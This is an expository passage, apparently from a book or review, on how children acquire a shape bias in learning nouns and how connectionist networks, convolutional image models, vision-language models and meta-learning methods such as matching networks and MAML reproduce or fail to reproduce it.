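This offers another explanation for the results of Soja and colleagues, whose two-year-olds may have chosen by material because the shapes gave them little information. Samuelson and Smith point out that on many trials the material match was a scatter of irregular bits with no shape to compare. The explanation is incomplete, because Soja and colleagues varied how constructed their shapes were and found no effect, although even their unconstructed shapes differed a good deal from one another.

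Colunga and Smith noticed that, among the early nouns, only "egg" clearly covers both solid and non-solid things. They therefore also predicted that networks trained on these nouns would be less likely to extend a name from a solid thing to a non-solid one, or the reverse. When the shape match for a solid object was non-solid, the networks no longer preferred it and chose it at chance.

Children aged 30 to 36 months were shown a solid object, then offered a copy of its shape in shaving cream or hair gel and a solid object of the same material but a different shape. They reliably chose the solid object. When the example was a non-solid substance, 18 other children chose at chance between a shape match and a hardened version of the substance in a soft, natural shape. They preferred the shape match when the hardened version had sharp edges. Networks showed the same pattern, choosing the shape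 match with probability 0.52 when the hardened version had a soft shape and 0.68 when it had sharp edges. However, when everything was non-solid, the children chose at chance, while the networks preferred the material match.

Colunga and Smith call this resistance an "ontology bias", because it looks like a belief that solids and substances are fundamentally different kinds of thing. But a learner that merely counted shared properties could also find a gel copy of a wooden object less attractive, since the copy differs in both solidity and material. The sharp-edged case is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that children use the kind of shape as a clue to what sort of name they are hearing.

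### English and Japanese

If children's biases come from their nouns, children learning different languages should differ wherever the nouns do. Colunga and Smith had Japanese adults judge 167 early Japanese nouns and found nearly the same structure as in English. In Japanese, 78% of the nouns named solid things and 58% named categories whose members share a shape, compared with 75% and 59% in English.

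Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner found in 1997 that English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children nevertheless behave differently with solid things that have simple shapes, such as a plain lump of wax. Colunga and Smith trained networks on each vocabulary and compared them with the children. They then trained more English networks with two extra units, one active for count nouns and the other for mass nouns, a grammatical distinction that Japanese lacks.

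| Learner | Solid, complex shape | Solid, simple shape | Non-solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-speaking two-year-olds | shape | no clear preference | material |
| Networks, Japanese nouns | shape | no clear preference | material |
| English-speaking two-year-olds | shape | shape | no clear preference |
| Networks, English nouns | shape | material | material |
| Networks, English nouns with count and mass units | shape | shape | material |

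The English networks at first behaved like Japanese children. After Colunga and Smith added grammatical cues to the training, nine of the ten networks matched English-speaking children on simple solids, even though the test contained no such cues. In the training set, nearly all solid categories with a characteristic shape had count nouns, whether the shapes were simple or complex, and this shared marking made the hidden layer represent simple and complex solids more similarly.

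Because the repair was made after the failure, it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. But it corresponds to a real difference between the languages, and it gives grammar a smaller role than Quine conjectured. Grammar is not needed to distinguish objects from substances, but it may move the boundary between them.

Yucatec Mayan is a harder case because children learning it still sort solid objects by shape at ages seven to nine, although adult speakers sort them by material. Its nouns are closer to names of materials, so that a candle is roughly "one long thin wax". The children's behaviour could mean that the shape bias is innate and takes years of contrary evidence to overcome. Colunga and Smith reply that in everyday talk the Yucatec word for wax may mostly refer to candles, which share a shape. This is plausible, but it needs support from recordings of what Yucatec parents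 say to their children.

### A network that learned only one bias

Before Colunga and Smith, Samuelson (2002), in *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition*, trained a similar network on the regularities in early nouns. It acquired a shape bias but, unlike their networks, applied it to non-solid things as well. In a second simulation, Samuelson traced this error to the large majority of nouns that name categories based on shape.

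That cannot be the whole reason, since the vocabulary in Colunga and Smith's second experiment was also lopsided. A likely difference is the narrow range of shapes they gave to non-solid things, which biased the networks toward material from the start. Colunga and Smith left open whether the earlier failure came from the training regime or from a limit on such networks, but their first experiment makes a general limit unlikely.

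Samuelson's network may still be the better model of young toddlers. The children she taught 12 typical early nouns acquired a shape bias earlier than usual and extended it to substances. An earlier report of this line of work, Samuelson (2000), *Attentional Biases in Artificial Noun Learning Tasks*, directly compared teaching names for shapes with teaching names for materials. Twenty children aged 15 to 21 months visited the laboratory weekly for nine weeks. Half learned names such as "bucket" and "ladder" from examples that shared only a shape, while the other half learned names such as "lotion" and "Jell-O" from examples that shared a material. By the last week, only the children taught shape names had acquired a bias.

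A month after training ended, the children who had learned shape names also knew significantly more words than those who had learned material names. Ten untrained children progressed at the same rate as the material-name group, so learning material names had not slowed vocabulary growth.

The attentional learning account does not easily explain the failure to teach a material bias. Twelve names that all go with material are as regular as twelve that all go with shape, so a learner that only absorbed regularities should pick up either. Perhaps the shape names followed the same pattern as nouns the children already knew. Or perhaps material is harder to notice, as Sim and colleagues suspected, in which case toddlers start out less neutral between shape and material than an untrained network.

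### What the networks leave out

The psychologist Paul Bloom and others accept that children attend to shape but dispute the reason. They think a child takes a new name to refer to a kind of thing, and uses shape because things of the same kind usually have the same shape. On this view, naming matters only because names pick out kinds, which explains why three-year-olds also go by shape when someone asks for another object of the same kind without naming anything. This view also fits evidence that children consider what an object is for and whether someone made it on purpose.

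Colunga and Smith reply that talk of "the same kind" is itself a linguistic cue that children have learned to associate with shape, and that children do not shift their attention to shape when merely asked to group things or judge their similarity. A second reply is that purpose and manufacture could be further correlations that a child picks up with experience, but this could accommodate almost any finding. The opposing view has a similar problem. Samuelson (2009), in *The Dynamic Nature of Knowledge*, objects that when a child fails a test, anyone can claim that the child has the knowledge but the test did not reveal it.

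The networks do not settle the matter, because they provide little evidence about naming. No word unit is active when Colunga and Smith test a new object, so the networks would show a shape bias whether or not anyone had named it. But children's attention depends on what the experimenter says. To reproduce this, a network would need a signal that an object is being named, separate from the particular words it had learned.

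Kemp and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that Colunga and Smith infer a choice from the similarity of hidden activations, but an object can resemble members of a category without belonging to it. Most adults would still call a raccoon a raccoon after it had been shaved and dyed to look like a skunk. The Bayesian model computes the probability that two objects belong to the same category, which is what the child has to judge. However, training changes the network's similarities until things that would share a name lie close together, so they reflect more than raw resemblance. That may be enough to account for the choices of a two-year-old who knows only how unfamiliar objects look and feel. To classify the raccoon as adults do, the network would also need input about where the animal came from.

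Kemp and colleagues also object that the network does not separate knowledge about particular categories from knowledge about categories in general. Both are spread over the same weights, so it is hard to examine a successful network and say which overhypothesis it has learned. In their own model, one can read this from $\alpha$. Colunga and Smith can measure the bias by comparing the distances between hidden activations for objects that share a shape with the distances for objects that share a material, and these show that shape dominates for solids. But this method only detects a bias that the researcher thought to look for. The lack of separation is a defect in a model meant to show what the evidence supports, but in a model of the mechanism it is a defect only if children keep the two kinds of knowledge separate.

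Sims, Schilling and Colunga (2013), in *Beyond modeling abstractions*, argue that a model of development should reproduce continuous change, and that many models of early word learning represent it poorly. The 2005 simulations are limited by that standard, because they train a network on the vocabulary of a child of two and a half until it has mastered the words, then compare it with children of that age. Colunga and Smith acknowledge that this leaves the developmental sequence largely unexplained.

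The amount of training is also unrealistic. Even the shorter training in the second experiment presented 768 named instances, whereas the toddlers whom Smith and colleagues trained on "wifs" and "zups" needed only eight objects and a few short sessions. Those toddlers already knew some nouns, so the comparison somewhat favours them. Later networks have also acquired a shape bias from far fewer examples.

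## Acquiring a shape bias through ordinary classification

Colunga and Smith trained their network on 100 instances of every word before testing it for a shape bias. But a network that learns names in the ordinary way, by gradient descent on its naming errors, can acquire the bias from only a dozen objects. It is never trained to compare objects or to extend a name from one example. The bias is a side effect of learning the names in the training set, and a small calculation shows how it can arise.

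### How old names change what counts as similar

Suppose a network represents each object as a vector made up of a shape code followed by a colour code. Each code has length 1, and the codes for different shapes are orthogonal, as are the codes for different colours. The network multiplies the colour code by a weight $w$. We can compare two objects by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 for objects with the same shape and colour, and 0 for objects that share neither.

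Now compare a blue arch with a red arch and with a blue cube. The red arch agrees with it in shape, which adds 1 to the sum. The blue cube agrees with it in colour, which adds $w^2$. Every description has length $\sqrt{1+w^2}$, so the similarities are

$$\text{shape match: } \frac{1}{1+w^2}, \qquad \text{colour match: } \frac{w^2}{1+w^2}.$$

At $w = 1$ both are 0.5, so the network has no bias toward shape or colour. At $w = 0.1$ they are 0.99 and 0.01. Neither formula depends on the objects' particular shapes or colours. So if a network lowers $w$ while learning the names of cups and balls, it will also treat a purple spiral as more similar to other spirals than to other purple things, even if it was not trained on any spirals.

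Naming errors alone may not lower $w$ very far. When names depend on shape, training strengthens the connections that carry shape. The connections that carry colour start out at random strengths, and once the network names every training object correctly they do little harm, so they can stay roughly where they were. A common remedy is a weight penalty, which adds the squares of all the weights to the loss:

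$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily large weights count. In plain gradient descent the penalty multiplies every weight by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ at each step. If that factor is 0.99, a useless connection shrinks to a tenth of its strength in about 230 steps. The connections that carry shape shrink too, but the naming errors keep building them up again. Feinman and Lake describe such a penalty as critical to their networks' performance when the training sets were small.

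### Twelve objects are enough

Their first network was the small one introduced earlier. To make a training set with $N$ categories and $K$ examples of each, they generated $N$ shapes, $N$ colours and $N$ textures and used each one $K$ times. They named each object by its shape and assigned its colour and texture at random. They trained the network for 200 passes through the set.

Networks can be given the same two tests as the toddlers. The network's choice is the test object whose hidden activations have the highest cosine similarity to the example's. Untrained networks chose the shape match 35% of the time on the second-order test, about what guessing would give. Feinman and Lake used a score of 70% on this test as the threshold for a shape bias, because that was about what the toddlers had scored.

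They then repeated the experiment with pictures 200 pixels square, each showing a random polygon of one colour on a white background. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and records how well each filter fits at each place. The table lists the training sets at which each network reached 0.7, with scores averaged over ten networks.

| Network | Categories ($N$) | Examples of each ($K$) | Objects in all | Second-order score |
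|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Simple | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Image | 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.70 |
| Image | 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.75 |
| Image | 32 | 3 | 96 | 0.74 |

Both networks needed less data for the first-order test than for the second-order test, as Smith and colleagues' account of children predicts. Two categories have only two shapes, two colours and two textures, which combine into eight different objects, so the set in the first row must contain repeats.

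Four names with three objects each is close to the four pairs that were enough for the toddlers and for the hierarchical Bayesian model, but the amount of practice differed more. The toddlers in the longer experiment heard each object named at least 70 times over seven weeks. The simple network was trained on each object 200 times, and the image network on each picture 400 times, or 19,200 presentations for a set of 48.

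Pairs were not enough for the simple network because small random sets often contain misleading coincidences. With four names and two objects of each, the chance that both red objects have the same name is one in seven. About two thirds of such sets contain at least one colour or texture that predicts a name perfectly. With three objects of each name, the share falls to about 13%. The toddlers' pairs contained no such coincidences, because the two objects in a pair differed in everything except shape.

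The image network also differs from the Bayesian model, which learns best from many categories with few examples of each. With three pictures per category, the network needed 32 categories, or 96 pictures, to acquire a shape bias. With six or 12 pictures per category, it needed only 48 pictures in total. The Bayesian model is given shape as a feature from the start, whereas a network that has to learn about shape from pixels may gain more from seeing one shape in many colours and textures.

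### What the researchers built in

Twenty of the simple network's input units encoded only shape, so it did not have to learn that objects have shapes. Each shape was a pattern over these same 20 units, so a new shape activated connections that training had already strengthened. If each unit is on in about half of the patterns, only about one unit in 16 is off for all four training shapes. If each shape had had its own unit, a new shape would have activated only untrained connections, and learning the old names could not have helped the network generalise to it.

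For the image network, Feinman and Lake put texture in a separate fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. When they painted the texture onto the coloured surface instead, an untrained network already showed a shape bias. Using a separate channel removed this initial bias, so the bias that remained had to come from training, but it made the images less realistic. The names were also more regular than real ones, since every category in these training sets had a single shape.

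A control experiment shows how much the bias depends on the names. When Feinman and Lake trained the image network on names that went by colour, it acquired a colour bias, scoring 0.73 on the second-order test after only two categories with three pictures of each. Its first-order and second-order scores were nearly identical. Colour is easy for such a network because one pixel is enough to identify it and three numbers describe every possible colour. A network that preserves those three numbers can represent colours it has never seen. The network's filters were alike across the red, green and blue channels after training on shape names, but differed after training on colour names.

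These networks therefore have no inherent bias towards shape, and if anything they learn colour more easily. Toddlers seem to differ, at least when the alternative is material, since Samuelson managed to teach them a shape bias but not a material bias.

The experimenters infer the network's choice from similarity alone, because the output layer has one unit for each trained name and the network therefore cannot label a new object a dax. Colunga and Smith's test had the same limitation.

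### Growing vocabularies

The shape bias appears at about the time children begin to learn nouns quickly. Pereira and Smith (2008) say it appears when children's vocabularies contain between 50 and 150 object names. *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith, 2004) followed eight children from about 17 months, when each said fewer than 25 nouns. The children took a new-name test every three weeks, and their parents reported which words the children used. Children whose shape choices increased more over the study also gained more count nouns, with a correlation of 0.81.

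Feinman and Lake looked for the same link in 20 image networks. To imitate a mixed vocabulary, they trained each network to name an object's shape, colour and texture at once, with 36 shape names and 12 names each for colours and textures. Errors in shape names counted for 60% of the loss. They counted a shape name as part of a network's vocabulary once the network applied it correctly to at least 80% of the training pictures of that shape. They divided the first 30 passes through the training set into ten "sessions" and gave the networks a second-order test throughout.

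Across the 20 networks, growth in shape choices correlated with growth in vocabulary at 0.76. The correlation from session to session within a single learner was lower in the networks (0.53) than in the children (0.75).

The similarity between the correlations of 0.76 and 0.81 means little, because with only eight children the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. Some of the networks may also have learned everything faster because of lucky starting weights, which would produce a correlation even if the bias did not help word learning. The experiment measured vocabulary on training items, so it does not show that a shape bias helps a network to learn further names. The training study by Smith and colleagues is better evidence of cause, because toddlers who had received shape training went on to learn object names faster at home. Feinman and Lake suggest an equivalent test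 for networks, in which a large image network is trained on shape categories first to see whether it then learns ordinary photographs more easily.

### From polygons to photographs

What toddlers see is very different from polygons on white backgrounds. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) describes recordings from cameras on infants' heads, in which a few things appear very often and most things appear rarely. The three people an infant sees most often account for about 80% of all the faces. Smith and Slone suspect that children learn to generalise by first mastering a few objects from many slowly changing views. They cite experiments in which newly hatched chicks that had seen only one slowly moving object could later recognise it from new angles and also recognise other objects.

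They also held that machine vision could not learn as a toddler does, who recognises red and antique tractors after seeing one green one, because machines needed many examples of every new category. In the same year, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that networks trained on photographs can do something similar.

They used Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1,200 labelled photographs in each of 1,000 categories. After training, they ignored the network's own classifications and gave each new picture the name of the labelled example with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer. With one example per name, this rule was right 87.6% of the time on ImageNet photographs. So the features the network had learned through ordinary classification were good enough for naming from a single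 example.

To test whether the network favoured shape or colour, they used photographs of objects from Linda Smith's laboratory. Each trial offered one object with the same shape as the example and another with the same colour. The network chose the shape match in 68% of 50 trials. In 30 further trials with pictures from the web, it chose the shape match 97% of the time. In one of these, the example was a silver tuning fork and the choices were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. A second model, which also trained on one-example problems, took its input from the first and inherited its bias almost exactly.

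Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. All reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the laboratory photographs varied, with an average of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The bias was not reliably related to accuracy, and it also rose and fell within individual networks during training. Ritter and colleagues call this variability large, although a standard deviation of 0.05 amounts to two or three trials out of 50. The more useful result is that the average was 0.45 at the start of training and rose long before the networks had finished learning.

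They proposed such networks as a model of how people learn words from one example. But their trials only tested shape against colour. Cars and cups come in many colours, so colour is of little use in classifying photographs of them, and a network could learn to discount it without relying much on shape.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested shape against texture instead. They used style transfer, which repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Their 1,280 pictures combined the shapes and textures of 16 familiar categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories, and the networks chose from the same list. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that matched either the shape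 or the texture.

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%, and GoogLeNet, from the same family as Ritter's Inception, scored 31.2%. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a network can rely more on shape than on colour, and more on texture than on either.

The training photographs are the likely cause of the texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that can only combine evidence from patches nine pixels across, and so cannot detect an object's outline. These networks included the right category in their top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then replaced the texture of every training photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. With these images, the patch-based networks' score fell to 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted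 photographs had a shape bias of 81%.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied which features of training bias a network towards shape or texture. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. Using pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, they trained some networks to name the shape and others to name the texture, and found that shape was at least as easy to learn. One of their datasets consisted of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture differed only in scale.

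One cause they found is random cropping, a routine step in training. The network sees an enlarged, randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A crop of an elephant's flank shows the texture of its skin but not the animal's outline. Training ResNet-50 on the centre of each picture instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Distorting the colours of the training pictures, blurring them and adding noise raised the shape bias further. Together with larger crops and longer training, these changes brought it to 62.2%. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%, which makes sense if texture helps to identify what those photographs show. ImageNet contains many similar breeds of dog, for example, and telling them apart probably takes more than an outline.

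Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks' hidden layers contained more information about shape than their answers revealed. The preference a network shows in its answers is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about shape, and tests of its hidden layers may give a different result.

### A test closer to the children's

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) ran such a test in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They pointed out that style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object, whereas the objects in a child's test have texture only on their surfaces. They also replaced the choice among 16 familiar names with the format used for children, who are shown an example, a shape match and a texture match, and compared activations in the last hidden layer.

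On the original pictures ResNet-50 looked even worse than before, choosing the shape match only 2% of the time. Every model moved towards shape as the background was faded to white. With a fully white background, every model chose shape more often than texture, though ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet only just did. One of the models, which scored between 70% and 80%, had trained without labels on video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of six and 32 months.

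This was partly an effect of the pictures, because an untrained ResNet-50 also strongly favoured shape. The example and its shape match were in exactly the same position, so even random filters would respond to them similarly. Varying the objects' positions weakened the preference but did not remove it.

Their last experiment comes closest to second-order generalisation. It combined 16 simple unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures and placed the objects at random positions. The untrained ResNet-50 now chose between shape and texture at chance. After learning to classify ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that compares patches from anywhere in the image) both chose shape more often than their untrained versions. Ordinary classification of photographs had therefore changed what counted as similar for shapes the networks had not trained on. The effect was weaker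 than with familiar shapes. In most models it shrank as the objects grew larger, and some ended up choosing texture more often than shape.

Even these results depend on details of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested networks on silhouettes filled with texture on a plain background, and the networks classified these by texture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the fillings, which came from photographs of other objects, contained recognisable parts of those objects. They do not claim to have found the one correct test.

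### What a shape score measures

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that scoring shape against texture as a single ratio hides how well a network recognises either property. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Limiting the answers to 16 categories also changes the score. Averaged over many convolutional networks, accuracy on the original pictures was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when all 1,000 categories were available, but 20% and 30% with only those 16. The usual formula gives a shape bias of roughly 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

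The pictures are also hard for people. Kim and colleagues asked participants to identify the shape in some of them and the texture in others, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, compared with 0.98 and 0.80 on the clearer pictures the researchers made to replace them. If people often cannot tell what the texture is, their 95.9% preference for shape is weaker evidence of a shape bias. Geirhos's participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

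The objection about ratios does not undermine Hermann's result. As the ratio rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, the share of all pictures that the network identified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the network had become better at using shape and had not merely become worse at using texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time, rather than setting shape against texture, and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 28% when they cut the picture into a six by six grid of squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of parts as well as wholes. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended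 more on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, than on texture.

A network can recognise ears without detecting how the parts of an animal fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

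The best of the 86 models came close to human level. Two vision transformers had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on ImageNet's category labels scored 24% and the one trained to match pictures with text scored 78%. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly increased the conventional shape bias, made little or no difference to these scores. A toddler who extends "dax" from one arch to another is responding to the whole arrangement, so a network's conventional score could rise without the network getting any closer to what the toddler does.

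The same models suggest that language can strengthen a network's shape bias but isn't necessary for it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifted them markedly from texture towards shape, which fits the idea that words direct attention to shape. But the other models at the top of Doshi and colleagues' ranking had learned from images alone, with neither names nor captions, as had the model with the strongest shape preference in Tartaglini and colleagues' tests with white backgrounds. Feinman and Lake's polygons also showed that names can make a network favour shape. Unlike the networks trained on images alone, the toddlers in the training study needed to hear names.

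### New names for vision-language models

Researchers can now give the children's test almost word for word to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. These models answer in words, so researchers don't have to infer an answer from similarity scores. The models learn the new name in context, so any preference for shape must come from earlier training. In the tests published by late 2026, they favoured shape when extending a new name, but less strongly and less consistently than adults.

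Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude with photographs of toy blocks. In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. On average, the models showed a moderate preference for shape over colour. This preference was stronger in the naming tasks when the examples were pictures than when they were descriptions such as "a red cube".

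When objects were described in text, models gave more weight to shape if the description mentioned shape first and less if it began with colour. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint, because people tend to mention the most important thing first. A picture of a block shows its shape and colour at once, so it gives no such hint. Because the models' preference shifts with word order, it is less settled than a toddler's.

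Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) went beyond simple, familiar toy blocks in *Would you still call this Dax?*, building a much larger test from 90 things. A third were familiar, a third were hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and a third were entirely invented. Each had a made-up name. Image generators and simple filters then changed each thing in up to 20 steps along a single dimension, for instance by bending its shape, removing parts, shifting its colour or replacing its texture. Five models and 30 people saw the original with its new name and rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered version could have the same name.

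The changes ranked in much the same order for the models as for people, with ratings falling most when parts were removed or added or the shape was deformed. Most models' ratings stayed close to 7 when the colour changed, but one model's fell sharply, and changes of texture affected some models' ratings. The models gave far higher ratings than people did. Halfway through the steps, people's average rating for objects with missing parts or deformed shapes had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

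When a familiar object such as a chair was given a new name, the models often kept using the old one. They adopted new names most readily for invented objects. Children also resist a second name for an object they can already name, so this is not necessarily a fault.

The image generators made some errors, and Tür and colleagues found flaws in 18 of the 100 more elaborate alterations they checked. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones may well do better. But poor perception of shape does not fully explain the leniency. Tür and colleagues also showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects and asked whether the same new name could apply to both. People would be expected to say no every time. The model gave a 6, for "agree", in 30% of cases, mostly when the second object was an invented one, so some of its willingness to extend a name has nothing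 to do with shape.

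## Training on episodes

The networks that acquired a shape bias by naming polygons or photographs had not practised learning new names. Meta-learning gives a network this practice by training it on many small learning problems, with the explicit aim of making it better at new ones. Each problem, called an episode, consists of a few labelled examples and some queries to answer from them. Harlow's monkeys had similar training, in which each pair of objects was an episode and the first trial was the example.

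### The algorithm

Much of this work uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Researchers usually train on about 1,200 of the characters and keep the rest for testing. A typical training step goes like this:

1. Pick five training characters at random and number them from 1 to 5, also at random.
2. Take one drawing of each as a labelled example and some other drawings of the same five as queries.
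3. Let the network number the queries, given the examples, and compute the loss.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then start again with five new characters.

Machine-learning researchers call this five-way one-shot classification, meaning five categories with one example of each. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. There are about 20 trillion ways to choose five of the 1,200 characters, so the same set hardly ever comes up twice, although each character appears many times. The source of the problems, here the procedure in steps 1 and 2, is called the task distribution.

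Training looks for the weights $w$ that make the average loss over episodes as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{episodes}}\Big[-\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\log p_w(y \mid x, S)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of labelled examples, $Q$ is the set of queries $x$ with their right answers $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the task distribution. Without $S$ this would be the loss for ordinary classification. Including $S$ lets the network lower its loss by getting better at using examples.

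Learning now happens at two speeds. In the slow outer loop, gradient descent changes the weights over thousands of episodes, and the network learns what all the tasks have in common, such as which differences between two drawings matter. In the fast inner loop, the network learns which number goes with which character in a single episode, and it can forget this afterwards. If the tasks were bags of marbles, the outer loop would learn that each bag holds marbles of one colour, and the inner loop would learn that this bag's marbles are black.

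Researchers have built the inner loop in several ways, which differ in where the network keeps what it has just learned.

### Keeping the examples in memory

A recurrent network passes some of its activations from one step to the next, so it can carry information forward while its weights stay fixed. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) used this for meta-learning. Each training sequence came from a different mathematical function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the answer to the new one. The network did not receive the current answer, because it would have learned to copy it.

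Two ordinary types of recurrent network failed at this even for simple logical functions such as AND and OR, but the LSTM, whose memory cells can hold a value over many steps, succeeded. Hochreiter and colleagues then trained an LSTM with 5,373 weights on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, with 1,000 examples of each. Afterwards it could learn a new quadratic function from about 35 examples. This was quick but far from optimal, since six examples are enough to solve for the six coefficients exactly.

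The length of the training sequences affected how quickly and how accurately the network learned new functions. On another family of functions, a network trained with 64 examples per function needed about 10 examples to learn a new one, while a network trained with 1,000 needed about 50 but ended up more accurate. In a long sequence, the first few errors make up little of the total loss, so training does less to make the network learn quickly.

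Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to Omniglot in *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*. They gave the network a separate memory, where it could store a description of each drawing and later look up the stored description most like a new drawing. An episode was a run of 50 drawings of five characters. The network had to give the number assigned to each drawing's character, and received the right number one step later. After 100,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on characters it had not seen before. The table shows how often each learner was right the first, second, fifth and tenth time that a character appeared in an episode.

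| Learner | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no memory | 24.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| LSTM | 24.4% | 49.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Network with separate memory | 36.4% | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| People | 34.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

The network with no memory stayed near chance because nothing in a drawing reveals its number. No learner can know a character's number the first time it appears in an episode, but a learner that recognises the character as new can rule out the numbers already in use. Doing this perfectly would make it right 46% of the time on first appearances, and both the people and the network with separate memory scored between chance and that figure.

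The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because participants saw one drawing at a time and could not look back or take notes. The test therefore measured how well they remembered arbitrary pairs of characters and digits as much as how well they generalised. With fifteen characters, the task was so hard and discouraging that Santoro and colleagues could not collect enough data from people.

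### Comparing the query with stored examples

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, simplified the inner loop. Their network stores the examples and compares the query with each of them. It turns every picture into a list of activations, computes the cosine similarity $c$ between the query $\hat x$ and each example $x_i$, and converts the similarities into weights that add up to one:

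$$a(\hat x, x_i) = \frac{e^{c(\hat x,\, x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{c(\hat x,\, x_j)}}$$

The probability of a label is the total weight of the examples with that label. Suppose the query has a similarity of 0.9 to the example labelled 3 and 0.1 to each of the other four. Label 3 then gets a probability of 0.36 and the other labels get 0.16 each, so the network predicts 3.

Ritter and colleagues used almost the same rule to test Inception for a shape bias, but the outer loop was different. Inception learned descriptions of pictures that suited naming 1,000 fixed categories, whereas a matching network learns descriptions that make this comparison give the right answer. On five-way one-shot tests with 118 ImageNet categories left out of training, the matching network made just over half as many errors as the comparison did with Inception's descriptions.

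The simple form of the network describes each picture separately, so the examples cannot change how much shape or colour counts in the comparison. For instance, it cannot switch to colour when two examples share a colour but not a shape. Vinyals and colleagues therefore built a version in which the whole set of examples influences the description of each picture. This made no difference on Omniglot but raised accuracy by about two percentage points on miniImageNet, a set of small pictures from 100 ImageNet categories.

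### Learning the starting weights

The inner loop can also be ordinary gradient descent, provided the outer loop has found a good place to start from. This is the idea behind MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. In each episode the network takes a step on the labelled examples, which gives temporary weights $w'$:

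$$w' = w - \alpha\, \nabla L_S(w)$$

The outer loop then measures the loss $L_Q$ on the queries with the temporary weights, and uses it to change the starting weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \beta\, \nabla_w L_Q(w')$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the marble model). In practice, each outer step adds up the losses from several episodes. The starting weights need to perform well only after a small change, even if they perform poorly on every task before it. For the machine with a hundred dials, this means finding a setting from which slight turns of the dials can make the machine do any of the related jobs.

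To find the outer gradient one has to work out how the result of the inner step depends on where it started. For a single weight,

$$\frac{dL_Q(w')}{dw} = \big(1 - \alpha L_S''(w)\big)\, L_Q'(w').$$

The second derivative $L_S''$ takes a lot of computation in a large network. Finn and colleagues left it out, which means treating the bracket as 1, and accuracy on five-way one-shot miniImageNet hardly changed (48.1% without it, 48.7% with it). So most of the benefit comes from measuring the gradient after the inner step.

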